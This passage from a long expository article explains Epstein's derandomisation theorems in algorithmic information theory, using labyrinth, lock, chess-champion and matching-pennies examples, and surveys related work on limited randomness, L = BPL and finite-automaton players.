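The theorem provides a hero for each minotaur, and the hero may be different every time. Could one deterministic hero beat them all?

Suppose the hero starts in room A, next to a room B, and neither has the ladder. A minotaur that has a copy of the hero's program can run it before each turn to find out which number he will name. It then assigns that number to the door leading to the other room, so the hero walks back and forth between A and B until the game ends. This works against any deterministic hero, however long his program, and the minotaur's program is only slightly longer than the hero's program and a description of the two rooms combined.

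The theorem still applies to this minotaur, so some other hero beats it. The random hero also still has his 1-in-500 chance, since the minotaur can't predict his coin flips from a copy of his program.

A minotaur can't do the same to many heroes at once just by copying them all. Two heroes that have named the same numbers so far leave by different doors when they name different numbers, and the minotaur may have only one harmless door to offer. In the example with 1,000 corridors, a minotaur that defeated every hero of up to 100 bits would need about 90 bits of halting information, up to logarithmic terms. It can't get this information just by running all the short programs, because some never name a number and the minotaur can't tell how long to wait.

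### Honest doors

If the minotaur instead numbers the doors once and never changes the numbers, and any visit to the ladder counts, then a single deterministic hero with a short program succeeds in every finite labyrinth.

Description complexity ignores running time, so a crude method is enough to show this. The hero goes through all possible candidates, each a numbered labyrinth with a starting room, from small to large. He supposes that the first candidate is the true one and walks a route that would take him through all its rooms. If he hasn't found the ladder by then, he moves on to the second candidate, works out where his moves so far would have taken him in it, and walks a route through all its rooms from there. If the number of doors he hears contradicts a candidate, he drops it. Eventually he reaches the true candidate, and his route takes him to the ladder. His program has a fixed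 length that doesn't depend on the labyrinth.

This hero would need an enormous number of moves and a lot of memory. In 2005, Omer Reingold found a much more efficient method based on exploration sequences. Each instruction in such a sequence tells the walker which door to take relative to the one he came in by, such as "the second door to the left". Reingold showed how to construct a sequence that leads the walker through every room of every connected labyrinth with n rooms and three doors per room. (Other labyrinths can be converted to this form.) The number of instructions grows only as a power of n, and a machine can generate them with memory proportional to log n, which is about what it takes to remember a room number.

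A walker can follow such an exploration sequence only if the doors in each room have a fixed order and he can identify the one he came in by. Epstein's minotaur guarantees neither condition, and it could read the walker's sequence and renumber the doors so that the sequence fails.

### What L = BPL adds

Reingold's result was a large step toward settling whether coin flips let a machine with very little memory solve more problems. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the corresponding class for machines that can also flip coins and may err with a small probability. A random walker can test whether two rooms are connected while remembering little more than the current room and the number of steps. Reingold showed how to run this test in logarithmic memory without coins, but whether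 every problem in BPL was also in L remained open.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL. Fortnow (2026) lists this in *Open No More* as a full derandomisation of computation with logarithmic memory. Later that month, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted in *Complexity and Lean* that OpenAI had also posted a version for the proof checker Lean.

This also applies to harder questions about walks than whether two rooms are connected. One is how likely a random walk of n steps is to end in a given room, in a network of n rooms with one-way corridors. Estimating this probability is as hard as any problem in BPL. Since L = BPL, a deterministic machine with logarithmic memory can do it. Given a map of the labyrinth, such a machine can estimate the random hero's w for a walk of that length.

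But the machine has the whole map as its input and can look up any part of it repeatedly, whereas the blindfolded hero has no map. The equality L = BPL doesn't by itself give him a list of moves for a labyrinth he hasn't seen, and it doesn't cover a minotaur that reacts to what he does. It also concerns memory, whereas Epstein's theorem concerns program length. With unlimited memory and time, a short deterministic program can already calculate the probability of a walk from the map by adding up all the possible routes.

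The labyrinth theorem doesn't limit running time, so a 9-bit hero may take an astronomical time to work out his moves. For some repeated games, Epstein proves a bound that includes a limit on running time, under an assumption from complexity theory, but he notes that the method doesn't extend to arbitrary win/no-halt games such as the labyrinth. The method requires an infinite family of problems in which all the candidate solutions of a given size have the same length, and in the labyrinth the number of available moves changes from room to room.

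### A minotaur that rolls dice

In a sequel to the story, the minotaur, tired of losing to such short programs, starts to use chance. On every turn, it computes a probability for each possible numbering from the hero's past moves, then draws a numbering according to those probabilities.

A deterministic hero can no longer be certain to win. If the minotaur renumbers the doors uniformly at random every turn, every hero has the same 1-in-500 chance, even one who always says "1". The most we can ask of a short deterministic hero is to do about as well as the random one.

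For this case, Epstein proves that if p wins against q with probability greater than 2^(−s), then some deterministic agent wins with probability greater than 2^(−s−1) and has

K(agent) ≤ K(p) + 2s + I((p,q);H), to logarithmic precision.

For the labyrinth, this means roughly 2 log(c/d) bits for a winning chance above d/4.03c. In the example, s is 9, so the hero needs about 18 bits, twice as many as before, to win about one game in 1,000. Epstein also shows that the agent can keep any fixed fraction below 1 of the 2^(−s) chance, rather than just half, though the number of bits then includes a constant that depends on the fraction.

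The 2s comes from the way the proof samples agents. Epstein first replaces the environment with a finite sketch, a tree of winning games in which each of the environment's moves has a weight no larger than its true probability. An agent's chance of winning the actual game is therefore at least as high as its success on the sketch. A program can compute such a sketch even if it can only approximate the true probabilities from below.

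Next, draw N deterministic agents from p and take the average of their success on the sketch. The expected value is above 2^(−s). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Epstein uses it to show that the average falls to 2^(−s−1) or below with probability less than

2 exp(−N / 2^(2s+2)).

N therefore has to be a multiple of 2^(2s) to make failure unlikely, and picking one agent out of that many takes about 2s bits. The rest of the proof is the same as for the lock, with sketches in place of locks. A good list can't fail on a typical sketch. If the average over the agents on the list is above 2^(−s−1), at least one of them is also above 2^(−s−1).

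### The second s is unnecessary

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for as much variation as a fair coin has, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with a tiny average varies much less. A multiplicative Chernoff bound takes account of this. For N independent quantities between 0 and 1 with expected value μ, the average is at most μ/2 with probability at most

exp(−Nμ/8).

Here μ is above 2^(−s), so N = 8β × 2^s agents are enough to bring the probability of failure down to e^(−β). Picking one of them takes s + 3 + log β bits. The number of agents enters Epstein's proof only through the length of this index, and the other steps go through unchanged. The bound becomes

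K(agent) ≤ K(p) + s + I((p,q);H), to logarithmic precision,

for the same winning probability of more than 2^(−s−1).

The same conclusion follows without either inequality, because the proof needs only one good agent on the list. In the labyrinth, the heroes drawn from the random hero win with an average probability of 1/500. At least 1 in 1,000 of them must be good, meaning that their chance of winning is above 1/1,000. If fewer were, the good heroes would contribute less than 1/1,000 to the average even if they always won, and the rest would contribute at most 1/1,000, so the average would be below 1/500. The probability that a list of 20,000 heroes contains no good one is therefore at most 0.999^20,000, again about two in a billion.

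For roughly the same safety margin, Epstein's version of Hoeffding's inequality requires about 20 million heroes, and picking one takes 24 bits. The Chernoff bound requires 80,000 heroes and 16 bits, and the direct argument requires 20,000 heroes and 14 bits.

The remaining s can't be removed in general. A deterministic minotaur is a special case of a random one, and by the counting argument, most shuffling minotaurs with fixed tables require about log(c/d) bits.

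Against many minotaurs that roll dice, however, the hero needs fewer bits. The random hero's success depends partly on his own coin flips and partly on the minotaur's dice, and a program can store only his flips. We can group the deterministic heroes by their chance of winning, with each group covering a factor of two. Only about s groups matter, so one of them must contribute at least roughly 1/s of the average. If that group makes up a fraction 2^(−j) of all the heroes, its members win with probability about 2^(−(s−j)), up to a factor of order s. Picking a member takes about j bits. With a deterministic minotaur, j is close to s and the hero always wins. With a minotaur that reshuffles uniformly on every turn, j is zero because all heroes are equally good.

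### Buying part of a win

A hero can also store some of the bits and leave the rest to his own luck. Epstein calls this partial derandomisation. Against a deterministic environment that p beats with probability w, for any whole number r below −log w, there is a randomised agent that wins with probability of about 2^(−r) and has

K(agent) ≤ K(p) − log w − r + K(r) + I((p,q);H), to logarithmic precision.

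For example, the list of 10,000 heroes can be divided into 313 blocks of up to 32. Naming the block that contains the winner takes a little over 8 bits instead of 13. A hero who knows the block and picks one of its members at random wins with probability at least 1/32, compared with 1/500 for a hero who stores nothing. Each further bit halves the block and doubles his chance.

Epstein's proof uses a version of the sequence theorem that finds a short description of a set of 2^r strings, at least one of which encodes a winner. On each turn, the agent can look at the strings that agree with its moves so far and choose each action with probability equal to the fraction of those strings that specify it. This gives the same distribution over games as choosing a string at random at the start and remembering it.

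The formal statement of this theorem omits K(p), although the proof includes it. The omission makes no difference for the random hero, because K(p) is a constant, but it matters a great deal for other agents. Suppose p is an agent that stores a lock's random 1,000-bit code and always opens the lock. Then w is 1, and the halting information is negligible. Without K(p), the theorem would imply that an agent of a few bits could open the lock every time, which is impossible because any such agent has to contain the code.

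## A chess champion beaten by many players

The theorems on locks and labyrinths start with one randomised agent and its chance of success. We can instead start with many different deterministic agents that all succeed. Epstein and Betke illustrate this case with a chess champion called Magnus, who loses to each of many young players. They prove that when so many players win, a simpler winning player must exist. Epstein's later work on games grew out of this result.

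### Players as sets of games

As in their rock-paper-scissors example, Epstein and Betke represent a player as the set of all games the player could take part in. In chess, Anatoly, who plays White, might choose between several moves in some positions. His set contains every game in which each White move is one he might make at that point, whatever Black does. Boris, who plays Black, has his own set. The games the two could play against each other are the ones in both sets.

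The example represents winning by limiting Magnus's set to games that he could lose within a fixed number of moves. A deterministic young player can beat him if their sets have a game in common. The win is certain if Magnus also plays deterministically, but could be very unlikely if he sometimes chooses at random.

### Twenty bits that don't matter

Suppose that Magnus is deterministic and that 2^k deterministic players, each of complexity at most r, beat him. Epstein and Betke prove that some player of complexity about r − k also beats him, up to logarithmic terms. If 2^20 players (about a million) of at most 1,000 bits each beat him, a player of about 980 bits should also beat him.

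In the simplest case, it is clear which bits to remove. Suppose a winner's program contains 20 bits that only affect its replies to an opening Magnus never plays. Changing those bits in every possible way gives 2^20 different players that all beat Magnus. Setting the bits to zero gives a winner that takes only about 980 bits to describe.

The theorem also covers winners that have nothing visible in common, in which case there may be no particular 20 bits to delete. Someone who knows Magnus can list the 2^20 winners and specify any of them with 20 bits. Those bits distinguish one winner from another but are irrelevant to winning.

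The winning 980-bit player may not be one of the million who played, because each of them could be incompressible at 1,000 bits.

Conversely, if a short player beats the champion, many longer players do too, up to logarithmic terms. If the shortest winner has 980 bits, adding 20 arbitrary bits about openings that never occur gives 2^20 winners of about 1,000 bits. A champion who loses to a 10-bit player also loses to about 2^990 players of up to 1,000 bits. So a champion who loses to only a million players of that size is very hard to beat.

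### Marking players in advance

For the proof, Epstein and Betke form the set of all champions that each player beats. Magnus belongs to at least 2^20 of these sets, and they need to show that he belongs to one with a short description. They use a general theorem from Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*.

Imagine a talent scout who works before anyone knows who the champion will be. A machine runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits and announces each player it finds, at most 2^1,000 in total. The scout marks each player with probability β/2^20. If a champion loses to 2^20 of the players, the chance that none of those players has a mark is at most

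(1 − β/2^20)^(2^20) ≤ e^(−β).

If there are 2^n possible champions and β is set to (n + 1) ln 2, then more likely than not, every champion who loses to at least 2^20 players loses to at least one marked player. The expected number of marks is at most β × 2^980, and the probability that the scout makes more than twice that many is below one half. So the scout can mark a winner against each of these champions while making at most β × 2^981 marks. As in the game between Alice and Bob for locks, there must then be a deterministic marking rule that does both, and a program can find it by brute force. Specifying a marked player by their position on the scout's list takes 981 + log β bits, plus a few for the parameters.

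The log β term can cancel the saving in this example. If n is 1,000, β is about 694 and the position takes about 990 bits, so half of the saving is lost. If n is a million, the position takes slightly more than 1,000 bits, so there is no saving. With 2^200 winners and the same n, it would take about 820 bits.

### Adding up every agent

In *Game Derandomization*, Epstein extends the count to all agents, including randomised ones and ones of any length. Each agent p has a weight m(p) under the universal distribution and some chance Win(p,q) of beating the environment q. Multiplying the two, adding up the results and taking minus the logarithm gives a difficulty score:

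ξ(q) = −log Σ m(p) × Win(p,q).

If q is deterministic and computable, the shortest deterministic winner satisfies

K(agent) ≤ ξ(q) + I(q;H), to logarithmic precision.

The shortest winner also can't be much shorter than the score, because it contributes 2^(−K) to the sum. Its length therefore differs from the score by at most the environment's halting information.

The theorem about many winners follows. A million winners of at most 1,000 bits contribute at least 2^20 × 2^(−1,000), so the score is at most about 980. If each won only one game in eight, the bound would rise to about 983. A single randomised agent that wins with probability w contributes about 2^(−K(p)) × w, which gives the bound from the labyrinth.

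To prove the theorem, Epstein combines all the agents into one universal mixture. One can think of the mixture as an agent that draws a program from the universal distribution before the game and follows it throughout. Its chance of winning equals the sum in the score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) similarly proves that a mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards.

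The mixture must draw an agent once and keep it for the whole game. Suppose a champion loses to an opponent who plays 0 twice or 1 twice, and the mixture consists of one agent that always plays 0 and one that always plays 1. The mixture wins every time if it keeps the agent it drew, but only half the time if it draws again before the second move.

The derandomisation theorem would complete the proof if the mixture were computable. But some programs never output a move, so computing the mixture can stall forever in the middle of a game. As with the universal distribution, a program can only approximate the mixture's probabilities from below.

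Against a particular q, a finite approximation is enough, because after some number of steps T its chance of winning is at least a fixed fraction of the full sum. Assigning the missing probability to arbitrary moves then gives an ordinary randomised agent. However, T may be a huge number with no short description, so storing it in the agent could take more bits than the theorem allows.

Epstein solves this by running the approximation for longer than necessary, which does no harm because its probabilities only increase. He picks a running time determined by the first n or so binary digits of Ω, the halting probability. Storing these digits takes about n bits, but q and the score determine T, and T together with n determines the digits. So q already contains about n bits of halting information, which are included in the term I(q;H).

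For most environments, the new bound is no smaller than the old one with the best choice of p. Epstein shows that adding up all the agents improves on the best single agent by at most about the environment's halting information. He values the score mainly because it is easier to work with.

### The error terms of 2011 and 2024

The scout needs a list that works for every possible champion, so the number of champions affects the bound. Epstein and Betke measure a champion by Levin complexity, which counts running time as well as program length, as in Levin's search for a lock's code. A program can list all objects up to any given Levin complexity, which isn't true of K. Their error term is the sum of a multiple of the logarithm of the champion's Levin complexity, logarithms of k and r, and a term for the complexity of the set of permitted players.

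The 2024 proof needs a list that works only for champions typical of some simple distribution, as in the proof for locks. The champion's size then matters much less, but its halting information enters the bound. Four examples show the difference, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms:

| Environment | 2011: logarithm of Levin complexity | 2024: halting information |
|---|---|---|
| Champion who plays from a table of a million coin tosses | about 20 bits | about 0 |
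| Champion with a 100-bit program that runs for an astronomical time, in games of n bits | up to about n bits | at most about 100 bits |
| Champion who has memorised 1,000 digits of Ω | about 10 bits | about 1,000 bits |
| Lock that opens only to incompressible n-bit codes | about n bits | about n bits |

The 2011 bound is much better against the champion who has memorised digits of Ω, but under the Independence Postulate nobody should ever meet such a champion. The 2024 bound is better against a champion with a large table of coin tosses. Neither bound is small for the incompressible lock, because no short agent opens it.

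### Stripping a winner down

Suppose a 1,000-bit player beats Magnus and shares only 50 bits of information with him. Perhaps most of its program is a library of openings he never plays. Is there a 50-bit player that also beats him?

Epstein and Betke show that, up to their error term, some program of about 50 bits also beats Magnus. Someone who knows Magnus still needs about 950 bits to describe the 1,000-bit winner. One way to describe it is to run every program of up to 1,000 bits against Magnus, list the winners as they turn up, and give this winner's position on the list. If there were far fewer than 2^950 winners, the position would take far fewer than the 950 or so bits that any description needs. So there must be about 2^950 winners, and the theorem about many winners gives one of about 1,000 − 950 = 50 bits.

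Epstein's version also covers randomised agents. For any agent p that has some chance of beating a deterministic environment q, there is a deterministic winner with

K(agent) ≤ I(p;q) − log Win(p,q) + I(q;H), to logarithmic precision,

where I(p;q) is the information that p and q share.

The new winner may play nothing like the old one, because the proof picks it from a list instead of editing the original program. In the rock-paper-scissors example with 1,000 random moves, a player who wins every round has little information to remove, because it shares all 1,585 bits with the environment. The example doesn't settle whether success requires shared information in general, a question that comes up again with regulators.

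### Rebuilding an opponent from one game

Epstein and Betke use the same method to ask how much a single game reveals about an opponent. After playing Boris, Anatoly can use his own strategy, the record of the game and a logarithmic number of extra bits to construct an impersonator, Bob, who could have played the same game. Describing Bob to someone who already knows Anatoly takes no more bits than the game reveals about Boris, up to logarithmic terms.

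For example, suppose Anatoly plays deterministically and Boris sometimes tosses a coin to choose between two moves. For someone who knows Anatoly, the game might take 100 bits to describe, 40 of which record Boris's coin tosses. The game then reveals 60 bits about Boris, so Bob takes about 60 bits to describe. A player who repeated Boris's moves would take about 100.

Bob imitates Boris in this one game and may play quite differently in any other. The result is also nearly trivial if Bob may be a player who could make any legal move at any time, because such a player could have taken part in every game and takes almost no bits to describe. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's theorem requires the simpler set to be about as large as the original, and the same condition here would give Bob about as many possible games as Boris.

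### When only some players may enter

A tournament might admit only certain kinds of players. Epstein and Betke call the collection of permitted players a player space, and their theorems find the simpler winner within it. The scout's method guarantees that this winner is permitted, because the scout marks only players that the machine announces, and the machine can announce only permitted ones. *Algorithmic statistics: forty years later* (2016) gives an easier proof for sets without restrictions, but that proof constructs new sets, which may fall outside the permitted class even if all the original sets belong to it.

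Restricting the players can make the shortest winner much longer but never shorter. Suppose every player must begin by reciting a fixed, random 500-bit password. Each permitted player is then at least about 500 bits long, even if a 10-bit player could beat Magnus without the rule.

Epstein treats the permitted winners like the codes that a lock accepts, and applies the set theorem to find a simple one. If 2^k permitted players of complexity less than r beat a deterministic environment q, then some permitted player S wins with

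K(S) ≤ r − k + I((q,A);H), to logarithmic precision,

where A is the collection of permitted players. In the version for shared information, a winner can be stripped down to what it shares with the environment and the entry rule together. The password counts towards this, since every permitted player shares it with the rule.

The error term in the 2011 theorem includes a multiple of the player space's complexity. If a million winners each take 1,000 bits, a 500-bit password that adds to this complexity could therefore cancel the 20-bit saving. In the 2024 version, the space adds only its halting information to the error. A random password has almost none, so the bound stays near 980 bits.

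Epstein hopes that restricted agent spaces will connect these results with the Minimum Description Length principle, a statistical method that usually looks for the best compression of data within a limited class of models. He adds that "it remains to be seen if such a middle ground exists."

### A short winner that nobody can find

We can apply these theorems to an environment that nobody understands. Suppose randomly chosen players face an unknown chess champion, and about one in 1,000 wins. Unless the champion has a lot of halting information, some deterministic player can beat it with a program at most about 10 bits longer than the procedure for choosing the players. We don't need to look at the champion's program to know this.

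Sampling wouldn't reveal a million winners among 2^1,000 programs, though. Even if a million known players have beaten the champion, the theorem doesn't provide a way to shorten any of their programs.

The scout can make the list without knowing who the champion will be, but choosing the right player from it requires information about the champion. An agent that can play unlimited games could try the marked players one by one, but in the example this might take more than 2^980 games, or about 10^295. Even an agent that knows the right position on the list may have to run a vast number of programs to find out which player is there before it can make its first move.

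Someone with a copy of the champion's program could run all possible players against it in parallel until one wins. But the first winner found may be much longer than the shortest. The search can therefore give an upper bound on the difficulty score but, as with K, can't in general confirm how high the score is.

In a footnote to the *Occam Bound* paper, Levin says the analysis ignores the problem of finding short programs efficiently. He writes that such results are usually straightforward to adapt to limited memory but often not to limited time, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

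## Matching pennies

A player either beat the chess champion or didn't. In a game with a running score, an agent can aim for a narrow or a large lead, and the length of its program depends on the size of the lead it seeks.

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices together. One wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Suppose the agent and the environment play N rounds, and the agent gains a point whenever the choices differ and loses one whenever they match. The environment may base each choice on all earlier rounds, but it must choose before seeing the agent's current move. Epstein analyses this game under the name Even-Odds.

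### A few bits for a small lead

An agent that tosses a fair coin every round wins half the time on average, whatever the environment does, because the environment must choose before the coin lands. The agent's score over N rounds is a sum of N independent steps of +1 or −1, with mean zero and standard deviation √N.

For N = 10,000 the standard deviation is 100. A score of 100 means 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses, and random play reaches it with probability of about 0.16. To apply the derandomisation theorem from the labyrinth, let the environment halt after the last round if the score is at least √N. Raising a chance of 0.16 to certainty takes −log 0.16, or about 2.6 bits. The coin-flipper's own program has a fixed length, so Epstein gets a deterministic agent that scores at least √N against a given deterministic environment q, for large enough N, with

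K(agent) ≤ I(q;H), to logarithmic precision.

As with the labyrinth, a successful player can be specified by its position in a list of randomly drawn players. The probability that an environment keeps 100 coin-tossing players all below a score of 100 is 0.84^100, or about two or three in a hundred million. Picking the successful player from the list takes fewer than seven bits, in addition to the program that generates the list.

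Epstein proves that if the environment also uses chance, a deterministic agent of the same complexity reaches √N with probability above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Against an environment that tosses a fair coin, no agent can reach √N with probability above about 0.16.

### What a bigger lead costs

The same method puts a price on any score. If the agent wants to win a fraction w of the rounds, with w above one half, random play succeeds with probability of roughly 2^(−N(1 − h(w))), where

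h(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w. The cost in bits is therefore about N(1 − h(w)). For 10,000 rounds, the exact probabilities give these figures, before adding halting information and logarithmic terms:

| Rounds won | Score | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,050 | 100 | 3 |
| 5,100 | 200 | 5 |
| 5,500 | 1,000 | 77 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 296 |
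| 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,893 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The numbers of bits in the table can't be much lower in general. If the environment plays from a list of 10,000 coin tosses made before the game, any fixed agent has the same chance of reaching a given score as one that flips coins. By the counting argument used for the labyrinth, probably no program more than a few bits shorter than the figure in the table succeeds.

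An agent needs less information to beat a simple environment. If the environment is deterministic and computable, an agent that simulates it wins every round using K(q) bits plus a constant. This is very few bits for an environment that alternates between heads and tails. Simulating an environment with an incompressible 500-bit program takes fewer bits than derandomisation for any target above about 63% of the rounds. Simulating the list of coin tosses takes 10,000 bits, the same number that derandomisation needs to win every round.

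The lead of √N still takes few bits in longer games because it shrinks relative to the number of rounds. It is one point per 100 rounds when N is 10,000, and one per 1,000 when N is a million. To keep winning any fixed share of rounds above one half, the agent needs a number of bits proportional to N.

### Other zero-sum games

Epstein extends the result to repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with n possible actions per round. Over N rounds, a player who picks uniformly at random has a one-in-three chance of scoring more than c√N, where the constant c depends on how much the payoffs vary. Derandomising this player takes K(n) bits plus the halting information of the opponent, the number of rounds and the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, c is about 0.35, so some short deterministic player finishes more than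 35 points ahead of a given opponent after 10,000 rounds. If the opponent randomises, such a player gets ahead by c√N with probability above one quarter.

Epstein states the theorem too generally. The proof assumes that uniformly random play breaks even on average, which is true in rock-paper-scissors but not in every zero-sum game. For example, if the rules award the opponent a point each round, no agent can get ahead.

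A corrected version can compare the score with the game's value v, the largest average payoff per round that a player can guarantee by choosing at random with the right probabilities. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. A player who uses those probabilities every round has at least a four-in-five chance of finishing no more than R√N points below vN, by a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. Derandomising this player takes less than one bit on top of the description of the probabilities and the halting information. Against any given deterministic opponent, a short deterministic player can therefore do almost as well as the best randomised guarantee.

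### When the player has to be fast

The time-bounded description complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. For a player, the printed object is itself a program, which must produce each move in time proportional to the length of its input.

Epstein considers a deterministic environment that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For large N, some player scores √N against it and has a time-bounded complexity of order log N, plus a constant that depends on the environment. The time limit used in this complexity is polynomial in N.

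The proof assumes that there is a problem solvable in exponential time, 2^(O(n)) for inputs of n bits, that no circuit of subexponential size can solve. This must hold even for circuits with components that answer questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, this quick test succeeds?"

Read literally, though, the bound is no better than the one simulation gives without any assumption. The constant may depend on the environment, so it can include the length of the environment's program. A program that contains the environment and the number N can simulate all N rounds in polynomial time, list the winning moves, and print a player that wins every round by following the list.

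The assumption becomes useful if the environment can store a lot of data. Hard problems can be used to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) describes a generator of this kind, due to Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson. Its seeds have only a multiple of log N bits, but no circuit of a chosen polynomial size can distinguish its output from coin tosses.

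Suppose the environment is a circuit that contains a table of N² coin tosses. A somewhat larger circuit can take any list of N moves, play it against the environment and check whether the score reaches √N. Moves chosen by coin toss pass this check with probability 0.16, so the generator's outputs must pass nearly as often, and at least one seed must produce a list that passes. A player that runs the generator on that seed is fast and needs a multiple of log N bits, whereas a copy of the environment would take about N².

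### Every missing coin costs a point

An opponent who can run a deterministic player's program wins every round, so the player scores −N after N rounds. The same diagonal argument limits predictors. A player who flips a fair coin averages zero against every opponent, including those who know its program.

Game theorists call this kind of mutual safety a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies over N rounds, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin every round, which takes N random bits each. Budinich and Fortnow study what happens when a player has fewer than N.

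Suppose a player has 9,000 random bits for 10,000 rounds. There are 2^9,000 possible strings of bits, and each gives a deterministic version of the player. An opponent who knows the player's program can list all these versions and cross off those that don't match the player's moves so far. In each round, the opponent predicts the move that most of the remaining versions would make.

If a fraction p of the versions make the more common move, the opponent gains 2p − 1 points on average. The player's move also shortens the list, and the logarithm of its length falls by h(p) on average. For every p between one half and 1,

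(2p − 1) + h(p) ≥ 1.

So in each round, the points lost and the random bits revealed add up to at least one on average. Over 10,000 rounds, they add up to at least 10,000 on average. The player has only 9,000 bits to reveal, so it must lose at least 1,000 points on average.

The player can limit the loss to that amount by tossing coins for 9,000 rounds and then playing heads for the rest. In general, a player with (1 − γ)N random bits loses at least γ points per round to the best opponent. Budinich and Fortnow also show that when both players have the same number of coins, they need (1 − γ)N each for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than γ points per round by changing strategy.

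The opponent's method involves counting an exponentially long list. Budinich and Fortnow prove that far fewer coins are enough if both players must run in polynomial time and one-way functions exist. For any δ > 0 and large enough N, N^δ coins then give an equilibrium up to a tiny error. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. A one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, and the player uses its output in place of coin tosses. An opponent who regularly beat this player could be used to quickly tell the generator's output from real coin tosses, which would contradict the generator's security.

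*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if one-way functions do not exist, a polynomial-size player with at most N − 1 random bits loses to some polynomial-time opponent by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a power of N.

A player can also make up for a shortage of random bits with computing time. If the player has only a constant multiple of log N random bits, those bits can take only polynomially many values, so an opponent with enough polynomial time could try them all. But if the opponent's time is capped at N^k for some fixed k and the player is allowed more, the player can safely use a pseudorandom generator with very short seeds. Budinich and Fortnow prove this under the Impagliazzo–Wigderson hardness assumption and the existence of one-way functions.

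A player needs only finitely many coin tosses to play an endless game well if later rounds count for less. When each round is worth 1% less than the one before, all the rounds after the first 1,000 make up about 0.004% of the total value. A player who tosses a coin for each of the first 1,000 rounds and then always plays heads can therefore lose very little by being predictable.

### Secret sequences in place of coins

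In *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Hu (2008) studies deterministic players who play the game forever. Each wants a high long-run average payoff. Each can compute every function an ordinary program can, and possibly others, as if the player could look things up in an infinite table.

If both players have the same set, matching pennies has no equilibrium, because each player could compute the other's strategy and win every round, but they can't both win. An equilibrium requires each player to be able to compute something that the other can't.

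Hu's sufficient condition uses description complexity. A sequence is complex for a player if there is a constant c such that, for every T, the shortest description of its first T terms, using everything the player can compute, is at least T − c bits long. If each player can compute a sequence that is complex for the other, the game has an equilibrium with the same value as coin-tossing. In matching pennies, both players play the terms of their sequences in order.

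The players can meet this condition by each writing down an endless list of coin tosses before the game and keeping it secret. Two independent lists will almost certainly be complex for the players. No finite program can produce such a list, so a player who doesn't toss coins during the game needs an infinite amount of information beforehand.

The play doesn't have to look random in every way. Hu points to a sequence, found by Jean Ville, in which heads make up at least half of the first T terms for every T. In real coin tosses, the share of heads would almost certainly fall below half at some point. But the opponent can't pick out rounds that contain more than half heads in the long run, so the opponent can't exploit the pattern in Hu's game. Economists have applied randomness tests to tennis serves and penalty kicks to see whether players are in equilibrium. Hu concludes that players can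 fail some of these tests and still be in equilibrium.

This conclusion relies on the long-run average, which ignores any lead that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Epstein's √N points therefore add nothing to this average, since they come to 1/√N per round, which tends to zero. But players who stop after 10,000 rounds may well care about 100 points. Hu accepts that assuming infinitely many rounds limits how far the results apply to real games.

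### Players with few states

Herbert Simon argued that economic theory should account for people's limited ability to compute, an approach known as bounded rationality. A common way to do this in repeated games is to represent a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always playing heads takes one state, and copying the opponent's last move takes two.

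*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991; journal version 1993) studies infinitely long games in which each player picks an automaton at random before the game starts and play is deterministic after that. If the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has m, the larger one's advantage shrinks to nothing as n grows unless m grows exponentially with n, so even m = n^100 is not enough.

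The smaller player can protect itself by tossing a coin to choose n moves and then repeating them in a loop. At the start of each pass through the loop, the larger automaton is in one of its m states. From any particular state, the chance that it correctly predicts much more than half of the n tosses is exponentially small in n. The chance that at least one of the m states does this is at most m times as large, so m has to be exponentially large in n before such a state is likely to exist. The same counting argument applies to programs, with log m as the number of bits.

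However, a large enough automaton can win nearly every round. Ben-Porath describes one that goes through the possible n-state opponents one by one. It plays to beat the first candidate, and when a loss rules that candidate out, it moves on to another. In matching pennies, this takes about n^(2n+2) × 2^n states.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduces the number of states needed to 2^n times a power of n. The larger automaton only needs to predict the moves its opponent makes while losing every round. Those moves follow a single path through the opponent's states, and there are far fewer possible paths than automata. Makarov arranges many copies of the paths in random order and has the automaton follow each one until it loses a round. With positive probability, a random order beats every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds, so some fixed order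 does too. For n = 10, Makarov's construction needs fewer than a billion states, while Ben-Porath's needs about 10^25.

An automaton that beats every pattern a loop of n states can produce can't have many fewer than 2^n states. Such a loop can produce any of nearly 2^n/n patterns that differ by more than their starting point, and the automaton needs a separate loop of at least n states to beat each one.

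The larger automaton needs exponentially more states than the smaller one, but 2^n states amount to only n bits of memory. It therefore needs roughly one bit for each coin toss in the smaller one's loop.

With less memory it can still predict some of the moves. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, show that there is no sudden jump at 2^n. An automaton with about 1.999^n states already wins almost every round. Their results also imply that with 2^(θn) states, where θ is between 0 and 1, the larger automaton can't in the long run win more than a fraction w of the rounds, where

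1 − h(w) = θ.

The same formula gives the number of program bits needed for a given score. If the agent has half as many bits of memory as the opponent has tosses in its loop, the limit on its score is about 89%. Neyman and Spencer leave open exactly how well an automaton of intermediate size can predict.

### Program length, states and random bits

A player can look simple by one measure and complicated by another. Here are some players for a game of 10,000 rounds:

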